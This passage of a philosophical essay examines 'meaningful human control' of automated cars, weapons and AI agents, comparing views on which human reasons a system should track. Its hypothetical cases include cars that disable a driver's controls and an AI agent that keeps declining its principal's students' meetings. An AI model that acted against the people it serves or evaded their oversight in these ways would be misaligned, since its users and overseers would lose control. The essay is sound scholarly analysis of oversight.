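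On the view that systems should track intentions and plans, the relevant intentions include those of people other than the driver, whereas Michon's model concerns one person and her vehicle. Traffic lights and road signs reflect the intentions of the people who designed the roads and made the rules, so a car that stops at a red light is responding to people who are not in it. A car could then need less from its driver and still be under stronger human control than Michon's model requires.

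### The proximity scale

The ranking is called the proximity scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take the terms *proximal* and *distal* from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who used them for intentions, and apply them to reasons of every kind. They describe the scale as continuous. Only the relative position of two reasons matters, and people may divide the scale into as many classes as they find useful.

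Time is the first of two factors that determine where a reason belongs. The intention to steer right comes just before or with the turn, while the plan to drive home comes earlier. Radio delay does not change this order. If somebody on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, the vehicle responds about fourteen minutes later, but the intention to steer is still closer in time to the movement than the plan for the mission is.

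The second factor is complexity. A distal reason usually consists of simpler reasons. The plan to go home may include an intention to take a certain road, which includes intentions to brake, steer right at the crossroads and accelerate again. These last intentions normally can't be broken down further. The complex reasons affect the car only through the simpler ones.

Different people typically hold the reasons at different points on the scale. Drivers and other users tend to have proximal reasons. A government's reasons are more distal, and it expresses them in laws that limit what drivers can plan and intend. According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, companies and whole societies can also have reasons, and so can share in control. Their paper gives no example of a tactical reason, but *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) suggests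 overtaking, which fits between steering and going home.

| Position on the scale | Example | Michon's level | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most proximal | Steering right, braking | Operational | Driver |
| Further out | Overtaking | Tactical | Driver |
| Further still | Going home | Strategic | Driver or passenger |
| Most distal | Traffic law, the duty to help after an accident | None | Government, society |

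Reasons all along the scale can explain the same movement. In one of their examples, a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She is leaving it to go home, she wants to be home so that she can go to bed early, and she wants an early night because she hopes to do well in her profession.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this the accordion effect and credit the phrase to Davidson, though Davidson took it from Joel Feinberg. Feinberg used it to describe how a description of an action can stretch to include its effects. If Peter opens a door and this startles Paul, we can say that Peter opened the door or that he startled Paul, even if Peter had no idea that Paul was there. The proximity scale stretches over a person's reasons instead, so it leaves out effects that nobody wanted. If a driver frightens a cyclist by turning right, there may be no reason anywhere on the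 scale for frightening the cyclist. The scale can show which reasons the turn served, but not everything the driver might have to answer for.

### Two rules for a car

To show how an engineer could use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple algorithm for a highly automated car. It has two rules:

1. Ignore any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, and allow all the others.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

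The car therefore follows the driver's detailed wishes until they conflict with something further out on the scale. Two short stories illustrate the rules.

Lucy is driving home in dense fog on a winter night. She is a little afraid of technology, so she has left the autopilot off in her very expensive car. Near a dark alley, the car starts to beep, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a wrecked car still smoking on the road. Lucy then slows down and stops in a safe place to see what has happened.

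At first, her most proximal reason is her intention to drive the car herself. It doesn't conflict with any more distal reason, so the car lets her drive. If a law banned manual driving as unsafe, her intention would conflict with the law and the car would refuse. Once the wreck is ahead, her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. Rule 1 excludes the intention, and under rule 2 the car acts on the plan.

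Lucy doesn't know about this conflict because she has not seen the wreck. As with the blocked exit, the car has to respond to a fact that the person in it has missed. The reasons on the scale are all intentions, plans and norms, but these don't fully account for what the car has to respond to.

John lives near Lucy and is on his way home at about the same time after working late, with the autopilot on. When the car reaches the accident, it beeps and drives slowly around the wreck. John knows he has a duty to stop and help but does not feel like it. The car seems to be pulling over, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. A warning appears on the dashboard, the steering wheel goes loose and the pedals stop working. The car pulls over with its hazard lights on. It places an emergency call, and a recorded voice orders him to put on his safety vest, get out and offer help.

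John's intention to accelerate and his plan to go straight home both conflict with the duty to help. The duty is more general than either, and on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account it is also further away in time, so it overrides both. The story is meant to show that a car can respond to reasons other than the driver's, though they add that they are not campaigning for cars like this one.

It is also an easier case because the car makes John do something he already thinks he should do but is unwilling to do. Someone who rejected the law, or who had a good excuse for driving on, would have more to complain about. Even in John's case, the people who made the law and designed the car to enforce it control the car, and John has less control as a result. It would be misleading to call that an increase in human control without saying whose control increased.

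### The Tesla crash of 2016

In 2016 a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot when a lorry crossed the road in front of it. The sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and the crash killed the driver. Autopilot was a level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, meaning it could steer and control speed in some conditions, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had performed within its known limits and that the driver had ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel.

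Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discussed the crash mainly in terms of tracing. The driver may have lacked the right training to supervise such a car, or not understood how bad people are at doing so, and the name "autopilot" may have misled him about his role. If so, nobody in the car had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ask what tracking adds to this analysis.

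The car does well if it is judged only by its response to the driver's proximal reasons. It would have turned or slowed whenever he turned the wheel or pressed the brake, and he would have avoided the lorry if he had braked in time. This would be enough for a vintage car, which cannot respond to anyone's reasons in any other way.

The driver had two conflicting reasons. He intended to leave the driving to the car, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio infer from the fact that he had not touched the controls for a long time. He also intended to arrive safely. The car responded to the first reason but failed to respond to the second in two ways. It did not detect the lorry. Before that, it did not detect that the driver was in no position to step in, so when he failed to react to its warnings, it did not try to slow down and stop in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control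 gap. The driver had stopped carrying out his general plan himself, and the car was not designed to carry it out reliably for him.

The car's failure to detect that nobody was supervising is better evidence for the view than its failure to detect the lorry. Missing the lorry was a failure to track a fact, and it would have happened whatever the driver's plans were. Better sensors and an emergency brake could fix it without reference to anyone's intentions. But a system that allows a driver to hand over control has to take account of what he is relying on it to do, and this one continued as if he were still watching the road.

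### How automation can increase control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control, and that more automation can sometimes increase it. The Tesla already responded to its driver's use of the steering wheel and pedals. To respond equally well to his plan to arrive safely, it would have needed to do more by itself, such as detecting that he was not going to react and coming to a stop.

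This is an advantage over the idea of keeping a person "in the loop", which treats every task handed to a machine as a loss of control. Lucy has her hands on the wheel but is about to hit a wreck she cannot see. A system that briefly takes over the steering serves her plan better than one that leaves it to her.

However, automation helps only if it makes the system respond better to the relevant reasons. A car that drives well but goes to the wrong place would be no improvement. This argument also covers only tracking, which is half of meaningful human control. Software that makes a car better at tracking a plan may weaken tracing by making it harder for anyone to understand what the car can and cannot do.

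### Whether a machine can recognise reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider the objection that this asks too much of a car, which would have to identify people's reasons, arrange them on the scale and notice when they conflict in order to apply the two rules. They accept that machines may not have that kind of understanding in the near future, but reply that the objection rests on a misunderstanding. The whole system has to respond to reasons, so the people who are part of it can do some of the recognising, and designers can build a suitable response into the equipment in advance.

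A speed bump outside a school illustrates this kind of tracking. The bump cannot recognise anything, but it slows cars because parents and the council wanted slower traffic there. If the school closes, the council can have the bump removed. Traffic speed on that street therefore varies with human reasons, though the change may take months.

This works for reasons that somebody can foresee. It is less helpful for the two rules, which have to settle conflicts as they come up. No road engineer could have prepared for a wreck in Lucy's lane, and nobody in a control room would have had time to discuss it with her, so the car has to detect the conflict itself. In 2019 Mecacci and Santoni de Sio described the technology for this as "imaginary—yet quite imaginable".

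Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, found that models which take in both images and text change their driving decisions when the prompt includes human reasons, although they respond to some considerations much more than to others. But the researchers wrote those reasons out for the models, whereas a car on the road has to infer what its driver intends, often from little evidence. A driver who has not touched the wheel for ten minutes may be trusting the car, or may be asleep or ill, and the car should respond differently in each case.

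### Whether time and complexity agree

The scale measures distance from behaviour by both time and complexity. This causes no problem as long as both measures give the same order. They do in the example of the drive home, where the plan is both older and more complex than the intention to steer.

One reason can be more distal than another by time but less distal by complexity. Suppose a driver decides on Monday to sound her horn once as she passes her sister's house on Friday. On Friday she finds a bridge closed and works out a new route with five turns and a ferry. The intention to sound the horn is more distal by time, because she formed it four days earlier, but the new plan is more distal by complexity. If the new route does not go past her sister's house, the two conflict, and the algorithm cannot resolve the conflict until somebody decides which factor counts for more. Mecacci and Santoni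 de Sio do not say how to combine the factors.

It is also unclear which time to measure. The rule that cars must stop at a red light is decades old, which makes it distal, but it applies to what the driver does this second. It is also much simpler than most people's plans for the evening. The rule does seem to belong to a large and complex body of traffic law, but then its position depends on how much of that law we count as a single reason.

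The classes are also hard to apply. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) reports interviews in which efficiency appeared as a strategic, tactical or operational concern depending on the task. Coders who sorted experts' reasons into such levels initially agreed little on which were strategic or operational. This does not refute the scale, since vague answers would be hard to sort under any scheme, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio regard the classes as optional. However, their algorithm does depend on the relative positions of reasons on the scale.

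### Crossing a solid line to avoid a child

The order matters most when a distal reason is a poor guide to what the car should do. Suppose a child runs into the road from between two parked cars. The driver cannot stop in time, so she starts to swerve across a solid line into the empty opposite lane. Her intention to swerve conflicts with the law against crossing the line, which is the more distal reason, so under rule 1 the car would ignore her, stay in its lane and hit the child.

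A defender of the algorithm could say that this leaves out the most distal reason, the value of human life, which is more general than any rule about road markings and conflicts with staying in the lane. Adding it is sensible but doesn't save the algorithm as written, because Rule 1 excludes any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, and the swerve still conflicts with the law about the line. The rule would have to consider only those more distal reasons that have not themselves been excluded. The value of life would then exclude the law, no remaining reason would conflict with the swerve, and the car would let the driver steer around the child.

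The repair is easy, but it exposes a deeper problem, which is that a more distal reason is not necessarily a more important one. In the example of the turn off the motorway, the driver's most distal reason was her hope of doing well in her profession. If she were driving in Lucy's fog and intended to slow down, doing so would get her home late and leave her tired at work the next day. Her professional ambition is more distal than her intention to slow down, so the rules would require the car to keep up its speed.

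By time and complexity alone, a career is much more distal than getting home safely tonight. Nobody would design a car that put ambition ahead of safety for that reason, and a defender of the view would classify safety as more distal than ambition. But it is hard to see what would justify that classification except the thought that safety matters more. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that their algorithm seems to favour safety over individual freedom, but in their stories it does so because the distal reasons happen to be a safe arrival and a duty to help the injured.

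The rules also give no answer when equally proximal reasons conflict. If John had been taking a badly injured neighbour to hospital, he would have had a duty to the neighbour as well as to the people in the wreck. The duties are equally general, so neither excludes the other, and rule 2 does not apply because neither is more proximal. Reasons may not settle what John should do, but a sensible person may also know at once by seeing whose injuries were worse.

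Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can reply that the two rules were only an illustration. They say that other algorithms would express other policies, and that one that gave more weight to individual freedom could prioritize some proximal reasons. Reversing the order completely would not help much, because the car would let the driver swerve around the child but would also let Lucy drive into the wreck. Weighing reasons instead of ranking them by distance is more promising. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a controller that scores how well the car is serving each person's reasons, and that overtakes a cyclist despite a traffic rule once the driver's score for saving time has fallen too low.

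They say that which reasons a car should track is a normative question on which reasonable people and policymakers may disagree. This seems right, and it answers the charge that the view requires cars to let children die for the sake of a painted line. But the scale was supposed to provide an objective framework for identifying *and prioritising* reasons, so that engineers would not have to choose arbitrarily. If the priorities have to come from somewhere else, people can still use the scale to state them clearly, for instance by requiring a manufacturer to specify whether its cars put the driver's plans before the traffic rules, but they cannot use it to decide whether the cars should do so.

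## The view that systems should track normative reasons

Veluwenkamp holds that a system under meaningful human control has to respond to normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action, regardless of what people intend. For example, a car should cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child because the child's life matters more than the line, and this would be true even if nobody had formed a plan about it. Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that normative reasons vary in strength and people weigh them against each other, whereas a person either acted for a reason or did not. The proximity scale could not supply these differences in strength.

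### From intentions to facts

Veluwenkamp first argues that none of the things Mecacci and Santoni de Sio list as reasons (intentions, plans, values, goals and norms) is a reason. When a driver intends to steer right, there is usually a related reason, such as the fact that the exit leads home, but the intention is not that reason. He thinks goals, norms and values help only because they are related to reasons, so he leaves them out. Intentions are more closely connected to reasons, since people form them on the basis of their motivating reasons, but he thinks a system should track neither intentions nor motivating reasons.

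The distinction between plans and reasons matters in practice because a system built to follow a person's plans will act against her reasons whenever the two conflict.

Veluwenkamp describes Alida, who takes an umbrella on a dry day because she is wrong about the weather. He also imagines her failing to realise that coming rain is a reason to take an umbrella, which is a mistake about what a fact counts in favour of. He concludes that in both cases she has a motivating reason without the normative one, but this is true only of the first. In the second, she has a normative reason that does not motivate her. The argument requires an example of someone who treats a fact as favouring an action when it does not, such as a driver who thinks that a cyclist's slowness is a reason to pass him with an inch to spare. The example is easy to replace, but people may welcome a machine that corrects their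 facts and resent one that corrects their values, so the two kinds of mistake need separate treatment.

### The addict

None of this implies that a system should track normative reasons. To argue that it should, Veluwenkamp returns to the people whom theories of individual responsibility excuse.

Veluwenkamp's main case is a drug addict. She has good reasons to stop, since she would have a better life and more friends, but she cannot act on them. She does act on a motivating reason, since she takes the drug because she wants a high and believes it will give her one. If control meant responding to motivating reasons, she would have control. But she is a standard example of someone who lacks it, so Veluwenkamp infers that Fischer and Ravizza must mean normative reasons when they require a mechanism to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their tracking condition from Fischer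 and Ravizza, so they must also mean normative reasons or find other support for the condition.

A defender of intentions and plans can reply that many addicts want to quit. The craving is a proximal reason and the plan to quit is a distal one, so such an addict lacks control because her behaviour follows the craving and ignores the plan. This explanation doesn't rely on any facts that count in favour of quitting. But it doesn't cover someone who has been addicted for so long that she has given up the plan and no longer wishes to stop. Her behaviour now agrees with everything she wants, and it would be strange to conclude that she has regained control by giving up. Veluwenkamp's explanation covers her as well, because she still has reasons to stop.

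The argument is less decisive about machines. Fischer and Ravizza apply their test to the whole mechanism that leads to an action, and in the extended version that mechanism includes the people involved. A vintage car responds only to its wheel and pedals, but if its driver is sober and can see the road, the driver and car together respond to normative reasons. They will slow down for a child because the driver sees the child and the car does what she intends.

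Some designers rely on this division of labour. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes a robot that hands morally sensitive decisions to a human operator and makes the other decisions itself. It would identify the sensitive ones by features such as the number of victims and the risk that the building will collapse. The robot therefore still has to respond to some morally important facts to determine which decisions to hand over, and Verhagen and colleagues warn that an overloaded operator may miss a moral decision that the robot failed to hand over.

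The example of the addict shows which reasons the whole system has to respond to, but not which part of the system has to respond to them. The machine has to respond to the facts by itself when nobody in the system has the information or time to do so.

### The amended condition

Motivating and normative reasons can both be proximal or distal on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale. Veluwenkamp rejects matching motivating reasons with the proximal end and normative reasons with the distal end, because a person can be mistaken at any distance from the action. A driver may steer right because she believes this is a good way to leave the motorway, and also because she believes it will eventually help her do well in her profession. Either belief can be false, and then she has the motivating reason without the normative one.

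Veluwenkamp keeps the scale but puts normative reasons on it, so he thinks designers should build systems that respond to both proximal and distal normative reasons. He likewise argues that Umbrello's heating system should vary with a person's moral *reasons* rather than her moral *reasoning*, as Umbrello wanted, since the two agree only if she reasons well. The same correction applies to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who also ask for systems that vary with "patterns of (moral) reasoning".

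In the form borrowed from Nozick, the amended condition can be reconstructed as follows. A system tracks **normative reasons** if, for any action open to it:

1. if the relevant facts counted decisively against the action, the system would not perform it;
2. if the relevant facts counted decisively in favour of the action, the system would perform it.

The condition includes the word "decisively" because reasons sometimes favour no option over the others, which is the main subject of Kozlovski's paper. In those cases, the condition allows the system to take any of the options.

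A system can also do the right thing without meeting the condition. Kozlovski imagines hiring software that recommends against a candidate because of her skin colour. It later turns out that she forged her diploma, so there was a good reason to reject her. He sets such cases aside as coincidences, and the conditionals explain why they are. If her diploma had been genuine, the software would still have recommended rejecting her, even though the facts would have counted against doing so.

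### Back at the blocked exit

The lorry blocking the exit is a reason not to turn off, whatever the passenger intends and whether or not she has seen it. A car that takes the exit to follow her intention or her programmed route therefore fails the amended condition, while a car that drives past satisfies it as far as this reason is concerned.

Which route the car should take depends on why she wants to be home by seven. The car that tracked her objective took the country lanes, because no other route would get her there in time. If a babysitter has to leave at seven, that is a reason to take the lanes. But if she wants to watch a match that has been called off because of the weather, hurrying gains her nothing, and the car has better reason to stay on the motorway and spare her the lanes she dislikes. If the lanes are icy, the danger may outweigh even the babysitter's need to leave on time.

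A defender of objectives can accept most of this. The original tracking condition already required a system to respond to the facts as well as to human reasons. A car that combined the passenger's objectives with the facts would also drive past the lorry. If it knew what she hoped to do at home, it would also stop hurrying once the match was cancelled. The two views can agree in these cases because the passenger is mistaken only about facts. A case that distinguishes them needs a passenger who knows the facts and still wants to do something she has reason not to do.

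### If reasons depend on motivation

The amended condition assumes that normative reasons are facts that hold regardless of what a person cares about. Veluwenkamp calls this the dominant view but recognises that some philosophers reject it. Reason internalists, among them Bernard Williams and Mark Schroeder, hold that a person's normative reasons always depend on her motivations. If they are right, tracking motivations may seem to have been enough.

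Veluwenkamp replies in a footnote that many people find internalism hard to accept, because it implies that a thoroughly bad man has no reason to change his life unless something in him already inclines him to. Scientific belief raises a similar problem, because it ought to follow the evidence whatever the scientist is motivated to think. Some internalists, such as Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith, avoid these difficulties by claiming that everyone would have the same motivations in certain idealised conditions. On their version, a system should track those ideal motivations, and tracking people's actual ones would still be a mistake. Other internalists accept that the bad man has no reason to be good. Veluwenkamp says that, for them, his argument at least makes explicit what meaningful human control assumes about reasons.

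The dispute matters less in the exit case than it might seem. Williams held that a man who wants gin has no reason to drink a glass of petrol that he mistakes for gin. An internalist like Williams would likewise not send the car into the exit behind the lorry. But if a fully informed passenger wants only to hurt someone, this internalist may have to say that a car that does not help is not tracking that passenger's reasons. The car could still be tracking the reasons of the victim, who is strongly motivated to prevent the harm.

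### The flower bed and the casino

Kozlovski describes two passengers. One wants his self-driving car to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. The other, a gambling addict, tells his car to drive to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. A car that tracked only normative reasons might not do what either passenger wants.

Kozlovski thinks it sensible for the car to refuse the first passenger. He calls the second trip a terrible decision, but it seems wrong to him for the car to refuse it. Veluwenkamp needs to explain why the two cases differ.

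One reply is that Kozlovski has left out a normative reason. The fact that the gambler has asked to go to the casino counts in favour of taking him there, because adults are entitled to decide where they go. A passenger's choice to drive over the flower bed counts for very little, because the flower bed isn't his to destroy. The car would also do that damage itself, whereas any damage at the casino depends on what the gambler does after he gets out. Taxi drivers seem to draw the same distinction, since most would take a customer to a casino but hardly any would drive across a garden for one.

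The reply works only if the reasons for the passenger to act differ from the reasons for the car to serve him. The gambler has decisive reason to stay at home, but it does not follow that there is decisive reason for the car to keep him there. The car cannot reliably judge whose money he is carrying or what he will do with it, and there are good reasons not to let manufacturers approve people's destinations. The amended condition must therefore cover all the reasons that bear on whether the system should act, including other people's reasons. If it covered only the gambler's own reasons for and against going, the car would have to refuse to take him.

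His choice can justify only so much. He is an addict, and on Veluwenkamp's own argument an addict lacks control because he cannot respond to his reasons. It is odd to defer to his right to run his own life when he is least able to run it. The money was also meant for his child, who had no say in the decision. If the car should still take him, this has more to do with what information a car can have, and with who should police gambling, than with respect for his decision.

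The reply would also go too far if it let a person's choice outweigh every other reason, because a car that tracked normative reasons would then behave exactly like one that tracked intentions. The choice has to be one reason among others, and its weight depends partly on whether it rests on a false belief. The passenger at the blocked exit would not have chosen that exit if she had seen the lorry, so the car can go against her intention without going against her judgment. The gambler, however, knows where the casino is and what he will do there, so stopping him would mean replacing his judgment with somebody else's, which needs a much stronger justification.

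### Bad goals and the commander

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system may be under meaningful human control while "pursuing bad or wrong goals or values". Their example is the commander whose weapon could not comply with the laws of war but still tracked her wrong reasons. This is difficult to reconcile with Veluwenkamp's reading. The reason that motivated her can be wrong in a way that a normative reason cannot, because a consideration that does not favour the attack is not a normative reason for it.

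If meaningful human control requires a weapon to track normative reasons, then a crude weapon that cannot respond to the presence of people who ought to be spared is not under such control. Yet the commander who uses it is plainly responsible. An account that excused her because her weapon was so crude would be absurd.

One could answer that military advantage is a real normative reason, but that weightier reasons defeat it in this case. The weapon would then be tracking one normative reason and missing the rest. This answer preserves the wording of the 2018 paper, but it would mean that almost any weapon meets the tracking condition.

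Fischer and Ravizza offer a better answer by requiring a mechanism to act on the relevant reasons only in *some* circumstances. If it had to do so in all circumstances, nobody could be responsible for doing wrong. The commander chose to launch the weapon, but presumably she would have held it back for a strong enough reason, such as her own troops being in the way. She and the weapon together can therefore respond to normative reasons, although they did not on this occasion.

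This makes the remark about bad goals consistent with the normative reading, but it weakens the reading as a rule for designers, because a system can have the required capacity and still behave badly. The example of the addict supports requiring that capacity, whereas Veluwenkamp's advice to engineers seems to require good behaviour, which is much harder to achieve. He prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. The commander would then be responsible because she understood what the weapon could do and that she would answer for it, even though the weapon would still fail the tracking condition.

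The 2018 paper gives Veluwenkamp's reading some support. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that their tracking condition is morally neutral. They say that deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values a system ought to follow, so people who disagree about the norms may disagree about whether a system tracks the relevant reasons. That would make little sense if tracking only meant doing what the person in charge wants. The paper seems to contain both ideas, and Veluwenkamp is right to call it ambiguous.

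### Facts and available evidence

If reasons are facts, a system can fail to track them even when it makes the best use of its information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a naval defence system that classified an enemy missile as friendly because allies usually used that type. The commanders had reason to shoot down enemy missiles, but the system responded to the missile's type. They count this as a failure to track. But if the type was all the system could detect, its classification was reasonable given the evidence.

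Sometimes the evidence favours an option that is certainly not the best one given the facts. Suppose a car in thick fog detects that something is blocking one of two lanes but cannot tell which, and it can pull over safely with a ten-minute delay. The left lane is in fact clear, so the facts favour driving on in it. The car should still pull over, because if it drove on, it would get through only by luck. Frank Jackson made this point in 1991 with the example of a doctor who can prescribe either a drug that gives partial relief or one of two others. One of those two is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which.

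The facts matter as well as the evidence. A car with mud on its cameras has no evidence of the lorry at the exit, so it would satisfy an evidence-based condition even if it drove into the lorry. Designers need the facts to decide what a system should be able to detect, and the evidence to judge how it responds to what it has detected. People's responsibility also depends on what they were able to know, which is why Veluwenkamp would not blame an operator who lacked the information to assess a recommendation.

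### Replies since 2022

Much of the later work on driving still relies on what people want or think. In *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving*, a study of Tesla users, a driver who has reason to change lanes smoothly should get a lane change that she considers smooth. Veluwenkamp would have to object that she may be satisfied with a manoeuvre that forced a motorcyclist to brake. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) describes people as controlling a system by "expressing their reasons", often through the goals and values that designers build into it, but people can express only what they take to be reasons. Suryana and colleagues come closer to the normative reading when they ask whether a car follows the reasons "that justify decisions", though they also value being able to connect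 a system's decisions with human intent.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept Veluwenkamp's reading and agree that it applies to both proximal and distal reasons. The paper concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out long series of actions with little supervision. In its example, the head of a research group lets an agent handle her correspondence. Over a week the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, but most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. As their supervisor, she has reason to make time for them, whether or not she is thinking about it. On this account, many normative reasons come with a person's role, so designers can look to that role to identify them.

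Baum and colleagues want her to set out these reasons in advance in a "normative agenda", which states what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations it should take into account and when it has to ask her. They do not expect her to get it right at once, so she later inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda. For example, a rule that lets the agent decline unsolicited requests from the press may work until a request comes from a journalist who is an old collaborator. They also ask that others be able to challenge her agenda, because she may be unsure which considerations apply or how much weight to give them, and other reasonable people would write a different one.

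Between revisions, however, the agent responds to the agenda. If the supervisor forgot to mention the students, it will go on turning them away. It tracks her opinion of her normative reasons, and she can be wrong about these in both of the ways that Alida can. This is probably unavoidable, since engineers have no access to normative reasons except through somebody's judgment. The amended condition then works mainly as a standard for correcting instructions, under which the supervisor should change the agenda when it departs from her normative reasons, even if the agent has done exactly what she asked.

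## The view that the setting decides which reasons count

Kozlovski thinks the tracking condition should have room for different kinds of reasons. If the head of a research group writes an agenda for her AI agent, for example, the condition should cover the goal, the rules and the facts about her students that she puts in it. Kozlovski notes that people who write about meaningful human control use "reason" for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values alike. He defends this broad usage because it keeps the idea flexible, and different designs have to respond to different things.

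For example, a self-driving car might follow a passenger's instruction about where to go but ignore her goal of causing a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane. Other designs may give priority to norms and values, or to preferences. Which reasons are relevant also depends on the task. Rain is a reason for a car to slow down, but software that recommends careers should ignore it.

On this view, a system has to identify the relevant reasons, assess how much each one matters and act on the balance. In the form borrowed from Nozick, the condition can be reconstructed as follows. A system tracks the reasons relevant in its **setting** if, for any consideration, whether an intention, an objective, a norm or a fact:

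1. if the setting made the consideration irrelevant, it would make no difference to what the system does;
2. if the setting made the consideration relevant, the system would give it the weight it deserves there.

As it stands, this condition is too easy to satisfy. A car's maker can claim afterwards that what mattered was the programmed route if the car waited behind the lorry at the blocked exit, or the arrival time if it drove past. Pluralists therefore need a way to settle which reasons are relevant before the system acts.

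### A moral boundary for the system

Engineers already specify a car's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which its automation is designed to work, including the type of road, the obstacles on it, the weather and the expected behaviour of pedestrians. Outside these conditions, a human driver is responsible. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes a *moral* operational design domain, which also covers what the system ought to do. Everybody knows that people ought to use a hammer only on nails, even though it can also injure someone. The moral limits of a complex system are less obvious, so its designers should write them down.

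Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who include Veluwenkamp, list a mixture of reasons for a car, such as avoiding accidents, reducing travel time and giving older people more independence. For software that assesses job applicants, the employer may want to reduce discrimination, while the applicants want a say in how they present themselves. The researchers suggest that designers first map the environment and then use earlier cases, interviews and workshops to find out which reasons matter there. They expect some of these reasons to conflict.

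Physical limits are the easiest to enforce. Geofencing keeps a vehicle inside an area on a map, and some aircraft block pilot commands that would take them outside their operating limits. Designers could try to enforce moral limits by guaranteeing a low probability of certain outcomes, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that such guarantees would hold in practice. Moral considerations are hard to quantify and people disagree about them, so moral limits will remain blurred. People must therefore judge when the system should cross them, and may conclude that nobody should use the system in that context.

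In this proposal, the domain defines the situations in which a system ought to operate, but Kozlovski uses it more to filter reasons. A car's domain could rule out driving onto lawns except in an emergency, and could also rule out considering why passengers want to go where they are going. The car would then stay off the neighbour's flower bed but take the gambler to his casino, without judging either man's motives. The rule about destinations works like one of Raz's exclusionary reasons, because it prevents the car from considering the harm to the gambler's child rather than outweighing that harm.

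Such a filter makes the car's task easier because the designers have already weighed the reasons. This works for destinations but helps less with the rule about lawns. The car can apply that rule's exception only if it recognises an emergency, which requires it to respond to many of the reasons the rule was meant to let it ignore.

### What the control is for

Designers can't decide where to draw a boundary until they know what human control is for. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, complains that people call for control without saying why they want it. She distinguishes five purposes and argues that the human belongs in a different place for each. She does not discuss tracking, so the last column of the table is inferred from what she says about the others.

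| Purpose | Where a person is needed | What the system would have to track |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever tests show that human involvement works best | The facts that bear on harm |
| Responsibility and accountability | At any stage, if the assignment is clear | Reasons that the responsible person can know about |
| Morality and dignity | At the final decision to kill someone | A person's decision about that target |
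| Democratic engagement and consent | Among the people affected, who can challenge the result | Reasons that those people can put forward |
| Institutional stability | Wherever the public will notice | Possibly nothing |

The last purpose covers cases in which only the appearance of control is useful. Davidovic suggests that a backup driver might make pedestrians trust an automated car without making it safer. She leaves open whether that is a good reason to have one. But such a driver would not keep anybody responsible for what the car does, so this is not meaningful human control in the sense that matters for responsibility gaps.

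She also thinks that if the purpose is responsibility, even an arbitrary assignment of control might be enough, as long as it is clear. Kozlovski denies this. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the company could not have satisfied the tracing condition just by naming the safety driver as responsible. The driver would also have needed suitable training and a real chance to act. Kozlovski has the better argument, because a court that knows from a clear assignment whom to charge must still determine whether the charge is fair.

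The purpose also affects what a system has to explain. A user mainly concerned with safety may only need to know when not to trust the system, but a person who will be responsible for the results needs enough information to form a justified belief about them.

Different people can also control different parts of a system. A doctor can overrule software that reads medical scans, but the manufacturer chooses the data that trains it and a health authority decides which hospitals may use it. The patient controls none of this, though she has more at stake than any of them. If "relevant human reasons" meant only the doctor's reasons, the system could satisfy the tracking condition without responding to the patient's.

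### Rules for weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, work out in detail how control could vary with context. They hold that human control over a weapon must always serve three functions: preventing malfunctions from leading to attacks on civilians, making it possible to hold someone criminally responsible, and ensuring that machines do not make the decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. How much human involvement this takes depends on the context.

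They propose "bridge rules" of the form "if the weapon is used in this way, then people must have this much control". The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. By default, a person has to choose every target, though a program may suggest some. States could agree on exceptions. A system that only shoots down incoming shells in a predictable environment might select and engage them by itself, as long as a person can abort the attack. A weapon that fires at people in a desert with no civilians might select targets, but a person would have to approve each one, because the people there may be wounded or trying to surrender.

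Israel's Harpy NG shows why it matters where a weapon operates and for how long. It can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar, and it attacks without further human involvement. In that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school. The commander's reason for launching the weapon, though good at the time, would then no longer support the attack.

The two exceptions also require systems to track different things. A missile shield has to serve the objective of protecting a base and respond to facts about what is flying towards it. For attacks on people, Amoroso and Tamburrini require decisions to be traceable to human intentions, out of respect for the dignity of those who may die. A weapon that only responded to the facts, however perfectly, would not meet this requirement. Veluwenkamp could reply that the absence of a human decision is a fact that counts against the attack.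 If so, normative reasons explain why an intention matters, but the weapon still has to respond to the intention.

The default rule also covers cases that nobody foresaw, because a person must choose the targets of any new weapon that does not fit an agreed exception. The moral operational design domain relies on people noticing that a case lies near its boundary, which is harder when the system works quickly.

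### Tracking as a kind of alignment

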